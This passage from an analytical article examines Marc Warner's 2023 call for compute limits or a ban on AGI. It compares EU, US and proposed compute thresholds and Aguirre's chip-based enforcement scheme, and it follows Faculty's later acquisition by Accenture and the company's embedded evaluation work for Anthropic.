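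Somebody therefore has to keep revising the number, and the AI Act gives this job to the European Commission. The Commission's *Recital 111* mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to adjust it. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, reproduced on the Commission's *Article 51* page, still sets the number at 10²⁵.

It isn't obvious whether the threshold should rise or fall over time. It should rise as developers spend more on training if it is meant to pick out the most advanced models of the day, as in the EU. But Warner's concern was to keep anyone from reaching a particular dangerous ability, and for that purpose it should fall.

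### Chollet against caps, Aguirre for them

François Chollet, who created the widely used programming library Keras, rejected compute caps two weeks before Warner's lecture. Willison (2023) quotes him comparing them to limits on the size of databases or the number of transistors in a device, and saying "It's pointless and it won't age well." Chollet thought reckless uses of AI and monopolistic behaviour might need regulation, but that the technology itself did not.

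The comparison with databases is weak because a database doesn't acquire new abilities when it doubles in size, whereas more training compute has fairly reliably produced more capable models. Chollet's prediction about ageing is much better, as the arithmetic above shows, and supporters of caps accept it too.

Aguirre, a physicist, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. He has made one of the fullest cases for a cap on computing power, which he argues is like enriched uranium because it is scarce, expensive and hard to make. Software crosses borders in seconds, but one company makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and another manufactures most of the chips. A government that has authority over those companies can find out where the computing power is.

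He proposes a reporting duty for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and a hard limit of 10²⁷. No model had reached that limit when he wrote in March 2025. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each averaging 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would take about 230 days to reach it, so a run of that size would be difficult to hide. He also proposes a speed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on running a model, because a system that thinks for longer or faster can do more without further training.

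Enforcement would begin in the chips. Each holds a secret cryptographic key and could be set to stop after a licensed amount of computation until it received signed permission to continue. A chip's response time could also show roughly where it is. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a message within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the sender. In Aguirre's plan, the United States first asks companies to pause runs above the limit, then registers large runs and regulates the hardware. It then negotiates with China and other chip-making countries to set up an agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. The agency could lower the limit as algorithms improved, or raise it if safety research justified it.

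Aguirre admits that faster hardware would bring smaller and smaller clusters under the rules, and that people would object to the surveillance. He also concedes that compute is a stand-in for ability, which is a stand-in for risk, and that a cap is unlikely to prevent dangerous AGI "unless it is quite low". He intends his 10²⁷ limit to stop a runaway to superintelligence. For AGI he relies mainly on legal liability and licensing, with a government approving the developer's safety plan before training begins. Warner asked for compute limits on AGI itself, which by Aguirre's reasoning would have to be much tighter than 10²⁷ or come with a licensing system.

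### What a ban would take

Warner's other possible trigger for a ban was complexity. The easiest measure would be the number of parameters, but a smaller model trained on more text can require just as much compute and be just as capable. Aguirre proposes tiers based on autonomy, generality and intelligence, with the strictest licensing for systems strong in all three, which is closer to what Warner probably wanted. These tiers describe the danger better than a parameter count does, but two inspectors could disagree about whether a system had "strong" autonomy, while they would be unlikely to disagree about its FLOP count.

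A ban based on compute has a clear trigger and many requirements. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on extinction risk from AI, says governments would have to gather all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory and let rival states verify that nobody was cheating. Existing models could keep running. If monitoring failed, states might have to switch off their chips and let foreign inspectors confirm it.

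The controls would also have to restrict research, because better algorithms would otherwise let models below the compute threshold gain dangerous abilities. A cap on compute does little to prevent such advances. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 improvements used in two leading language models and estimated how much compute each had taken to develop. Half of them would still have been possible if developers had been limited to eight high-end chips.

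Policing research is the least attractive part of the case for a ban. Unlike limits on a few giant data centres, which affect a few giant companies, it means interviewing scientists about their work and perhaps forbidding some of them to do it. Warner did not mention this drawback.

### Disclosure and prohibition

The compute thresholds now in law mostly trigger paperwork, testing and reporting. Aguirre's limit would work quite differently:

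| Training compute | Where it applies | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | EU, as a rough guide | Documentation, copyright policy and a summary of training data |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| 10²⁶ operations | California, and New York from January 2027 | Safety disclosures and incident reports, with more duties for large developers |
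| 10²⁷ FLOP | Aguirre's proposal | Prohibition |

New York defines frontier models by compute, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* explains. But an amendment now identifies large developers by revenue instead, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

A disclosure threshold can be fairly crude, because if it is too low, a company with a harmless model only has to fill in forms or, in the EU, argue for an exemption. A cap needs more precision, since one set too low blocks a useful model and one set too high allows the system it was meant to stop. Disclosure is still relevant to a cap because a government can't limit something it has no way to measure. Barnett argues that steering or slowing AI development takes largely the same monitoring as halting it.

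The European Commission's *Article 93* comes closest to a ban in the EU rules. It lets the Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which can take that model off the European market. It does not cap the size of the models that developers may train, so it has no equivalent to Warner's "strong limits" on compute.

In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that more than 100 UK parliamentarians had supported the group's milder call for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Labour had promised before the 2024 election to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but the government had not introduced a bill by the time of the report.

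## How were his remarks received, and what has he said and done since?

Most of the coverage repeated the BBC story. *Human-Like AI ‘May Face Ban’, Says Government Adviser*, published by the technology trade site Silicon UK, reproduced most of Warner's quotations, including the hedged one about a ban. But its subheading described the purpose of a ban as preserving humanity, which is stronger than anything in his quoted words. According to the article, Warner also acknowledged that general-purpose systems get less discussion than narrow ones. That remark does not appear in the BBC article, and it would have been odd, since Faculty wrote after the alumni panel that AGI "typically dominates" the debate about regulation.

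Digital Watch, a news service that covers digital policy, made a bigger mistake in its headline, *UK’s AI Council considers a ban of powerful AI systems*. The line beneath it also said that the Council, a group of expert advisers to the government, was discussing a possible future ban. But the text names only Warner, and the minutes of the Council's meeting later that month do not mention a ban.

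Neither Silicon UK nor Digital Watch quoted anyone responding to Warner, and the BBC attributed the objections it reported only to "some" and "others". Much of the argument that week was about the extinction statement, which had appeared a few days before the interview. UKTN's *AI extinction warning* reported that some people working in AI in Britain thought the risks were overblown, while others agreed completely with the statement. Their reactions are evidence of the mood in which people read Warner's interview, but not of what people thought about limits on compute, which the statement does not mention.

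### Does AGI distract from present harms?

The BBC asked Warner about the objection that concern about AGI distracts from problems with existing technology, such as bias in recruitment software and facial recognition. He said this was like asking whether cars or aeroplanes should be safe, and answered, "I want both."

He was right that nobody has to choose between the two. But the objection is mainly about attention, and a government has only so many officials who understand AI.

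Lawrence (2023) raised a similar concern on 6 June in a letter to Chloe Smith, the technology secretary. He was Warner's colleague on the Council and interim chair of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, another government advisory body. He did not mention Warner in the letter, and nothing in it suggests he was replying to him. Lawrence was worried about the direction of the public debate and warned against "being drawn into simplistic narratives around existential threats". He supported the white paper's plan to strengthen existing regulators while watching for new problems.

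He also listed measures already under way. The Online Safety Bill would give social media and search companies new duties, and a competition bill would give the regulator more power over the largest technology firms. He mentioned data intermediaries, which manage data on other people's behalf, and a standard form on which public bodies disclose the algorithms they use. All of these could reduce harms that already existed in 2023, but the government would not have learned much from them about a company training a very large model. Lawrence did not argue in the letter that existential risk was imaginary, although elsewhere he has rejected the idea of AGI.

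The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), from a hearing that October, provides more direct evidence of distraction. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who had also sat on the Council, said she had heard that the government's Office for AI was largely occupied with organising a summit on AI safety. She thought Britain was slipping on skills and education as a result. Jeremy Silver, who ran the innovation centre Digital Catapult, said officials had left other work involving his organisation to prepare for the summit.

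Hall admitted that she no longer received official updates, so part of this was second-hand. She also pointed out that Britain had fallen from third to fourth, behind Singapore, in an international ranking of readiness for AI. That is weak evidence, because the government's focus on safety was only a few months old and could hardly explain much of the drop.

At the same hearing Lord Lipsey, a member of the committee, compared AI with a huge meteor, very unlikely to hit the Earth but devastating if it did. He asked whether ministers had avoided the question of what to do about a remote chance that AI would kill everyone. Hall first said "It is not going to do that", then that it would not happen "in our lifetimes". A little later Hall called existential risks hypothetical, "possible though they are", and if they are possible, Lipsey's question still needs an answer.

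Her order of priorities is easier to defend. Britain had still not regulated facial recognition, a mature technology, and deepfakes already threatened elections. She did support regulation, and thought the arrival of ChatGPT had increased the need for it.

Some of Warner's controls would help with both kinds of risk. An auditor with access to a general model can test it for racial bias as well as dangerous abilities. But a compute limit does nothing about a biased recruitment tool, which may need very little compute. Officials negotiating such a limit would also have less time to work on facial recognition.

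### Safety and investment

The BBC also objected that too much regulation might put off investors and stifle innovation. Warner replied that the UK could gain a competitive advantage by encouraging safety. He made the same case for Europe at the alumni panel, arguing that few bodies were yet taking AI safety seriously enough.

This argument works best when a failure hurts the buyer. A hospital, for example, has good reason to pay more for a forecasting tool that doesn't leave it short of beds. The argument is weaker for a catastrophe. Most of the victims would not be customers, and a developer might profit from a risky system until it went wrong, which is much the same reason governments regulate pollution.

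The argument also gives little support to a British limit on compute. A developer wanting to exceed the limit could train its model abroad, so Britain would lose the investment and still face the risk. Hall told the Lords committee that the companies concerned were on the west coast of America and would look to Washington for regulation. She overstated this a little, since Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, though its owner is American. Warner's reply better supports British spending on safety research, or a limit that many countries adopt together.

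Warner's distinction between narrow AI and AGI lets him support strict control of AGI while wanting narrow AI to advance quickly and warning countries against heavy-handed rules of their own. His Italian example fits this distinction poorly, because by his own account ChatGPT was neither narrow AI nor yet AGI. Italy also lifted its ban after about a month, once OpenAI had given users more information about their data and introduced an age check. Acting alone, Italy obtained these changes without obvious lasting damage to its own development. It would have had much less influence over a training run in another country, because it could not have switched off the computers. Warner's warning about acting alone therefore applies better to his own compute limits than to the ban he was criticising.

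### What Faculty stood to gain or lose

Warner had a commercial interest in the subject. According to the BBC, his company, Faculty, described itself as the only technical partner helping customers install OpenAI's products safely. It also built narrow AI and did its own safety work.

Strict rules for AGI could have helped Faculty. Compulsory audits would create customers for anyone who could carry them out, and limits on the largest models would not affect most narrow AI. But a cap might also have stopped OpenAI from building the next model that Faculty would be paid to install, and talk of human extinction might have frightened cautious customers. It is hard to say whether the benefit or the harm would have been larger.

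Warner's commercial interest is a reason to check his claims against the views of people who don't share it, but it doesn't make the claims false. Scientific reviews published since then have largely supported his statement that nobody can scientifically justify AGI's safety. His support for fast development of narrow AI deserves at least as much scrutiny, because it suited Faculty's business more than his call for compute limits did.

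### The year for "sensible decisions"

The AI Council held its last meeting on 21 June 2023, less than three weeks after the interview. The council's minutes record a plan to replace it with a looser group of experts whom the technology department would consult when needed. Officials said they would invite the council's members to take part. In October, Hall told the Communications and Digital Committee that no independent board was advising the government on AI. She wanted a new council with a broad remit.

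Warner had said that the next six months to a year would require sensible decisions on AGI. That period ended in early June 2024, by which time governments and companies had made several:

| Date | Decision | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the US government | Binding, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
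| 1–2 November 2023 | At Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration recognising that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm | None |
| 2 November 2023 | The UK launched an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models | No power to block a release |
| 21 May 2024 | At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to stop work on models whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce | None |
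| 21 May 2024 | EU governments gave final approval to the AI Act | Binding, with duties for general-purpose models from August 2025 |

Both the United States and China signed the Bletchley declaration. Of the measures Warner had asked for, governments made the most progress on transparency and testing. The American order and the European law used the amount of compute only as a trigger for reporting and other duties, and nobody set the "strong limits" that he had wanted "at the very least".

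Britain, whose government he was advising, passed no law on the subject. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said shortly before the Bletchley summit that the UK would not rush to regulate. In February 2024 ministers confirmed that they would keep the white paper's voluntary approach for the time being, although they expected every country to need legislation eventually.

Margrethe Vestager, the European commissioner quoted in the same BBC article as Warner, gave a more realistic timetable, expecting legislation to take two to three years to come into effect. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began a little over two years later, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year after that. Warner may have wanted decisions within a year rather than laws in force, in which case the EU narrowly met his deadline.

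### Standards before testing

In February 2024, Warner told the Guardian that the new institute should set standards for others to follow and should not try to do all the testing itself. Faculty was helping the institute with its work at the time.

His advice was practical because a standard would let several organisations run the same test and a regulator compare their findings. The standard might specify how long testers must spend trying to get instructions for a weapon out of a model, how much access they need and which results count as a failure. An institute that insisted on testing every model itself would fall behind as developers released more of them.

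The advice also suited Faculty, since a public body that sets standards and leaves the testing to others creates work for private testers. Still, the institute has good reason to do some of the testing itself. It would struggle to write a useful standard without having tried the methods, and a private tester that relies on developers for income has a reason to be lenient.

### Accenture and Anthropic

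Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK's Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026) reported on 6 January that Accenture, a global consulting firm, had agreed to buy Warner's company, Faculty. About 400 Faculty employees would join Accenture. The companies did not disclose the price. Accenture completed the purchase in March and made Warner its chief technology officer.

Warner told UKTN at the time that "the next few years will be hugely consequential for the world". He followed this with a point about business rather than the AGI risks he had warned of in 2023, saying that companies not built around AI faced a difficult adaptation and would need partners with technical expertise who could work on a large scale.

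Faculty soon took on a much larger role in AI safety. On 18 September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture would evaluate Anthropic's frontier models and that Faculty would lead the work. Faculty's tasks include attacking the models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Six days earlier, according to Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation* (2026), Dario Amodei had called on AI companies to slow the development of frontier models and give independent evaluators more access.

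Reuters described each company as committing at least $1 billion over five years, but Anthropic said only that each "expects to invest" that amount in building capacity for such evaluations. The companies also plan to work with other evaluators and developers. Reuters does not mention Warner, and his position at Accenture is not enough to show that he arranged the partnership or has a role in the evaluations.

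The evaluators will work inside Anthropic with about as much access as an employee. Outside testers usually see a model when it is nearly finished, but embedded evaluators can watch it during training, talk to staff and see how the company decides whether to release it. Anthropic expects them to check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and inform the public about risks, but none of these tasks includes the power to stop a training run.

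It is less clear how independent they can be. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture but considers pooled or government funding a better arrangement. Accenture also sells services based on Anthropic's products. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and training on its Claude models for about 30,000 Accenture staff (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture could therefore lose business elsewhere if its evaluation of Claude were damaging.

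Financial auditors face part of this problem too, because the companies they audit pay them. The usual remedy is common standards, a regulator that inspects the auditors' work, and restrictions on what else they may sell to the same client. Embedded evaluation has little of this so far. Anthropic acknowledged that there are no standards for what the evaluators should see or how they should report it. Two and a half years earlier, Warner had asked the British institute to concentrate on standards, and his old company is now starting the work without them.

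### Warner in October 2026

Warner spoke in October at an online event that Fortune magazine organised and Accenture sponsored. *'Close to zero'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported Warner's view that almost no large company or government process had been "really, truly reinvented" around AI. Most organisations had used it for peripheral work such as marketing and meeting notes. He compared them with early factories that used electricity only for lighting, before their owners redesigned production around electric motors.

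He had until recently thought of such changes as technology projects, but now called them "politics projects". He said Accenture had calculated that the pace would show no sign of slowing until close to 2030, and that energy shortages might begin to affect Western countries in the early 2030s.

An audience member asked who is responsible when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, goes wrong. Warner said that, in general, the head of the business unit is responsible for the agent's value, the technologist for whether it works and the security chief for its security. But he didn't think most organisations should worry much about blame yet, except after a critical incident such as a major security breach.

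This is close to what he had admired in air-crash investigation, where people who don't fear punishment are more willing to describe their mistakes. But an investigator still has to find out who decided what. A company that puts off asking who is responsible may discover after a serious accident that nobody kept the necessary records.

Neither Lichtenberg's report nor Warner's statement on joining Accenture includes any comment from Warner about AGI, compute limits or a ban. On both occasions he was discussing how large organisations can use AI, so the omission is not evidence that he has changed his mind.
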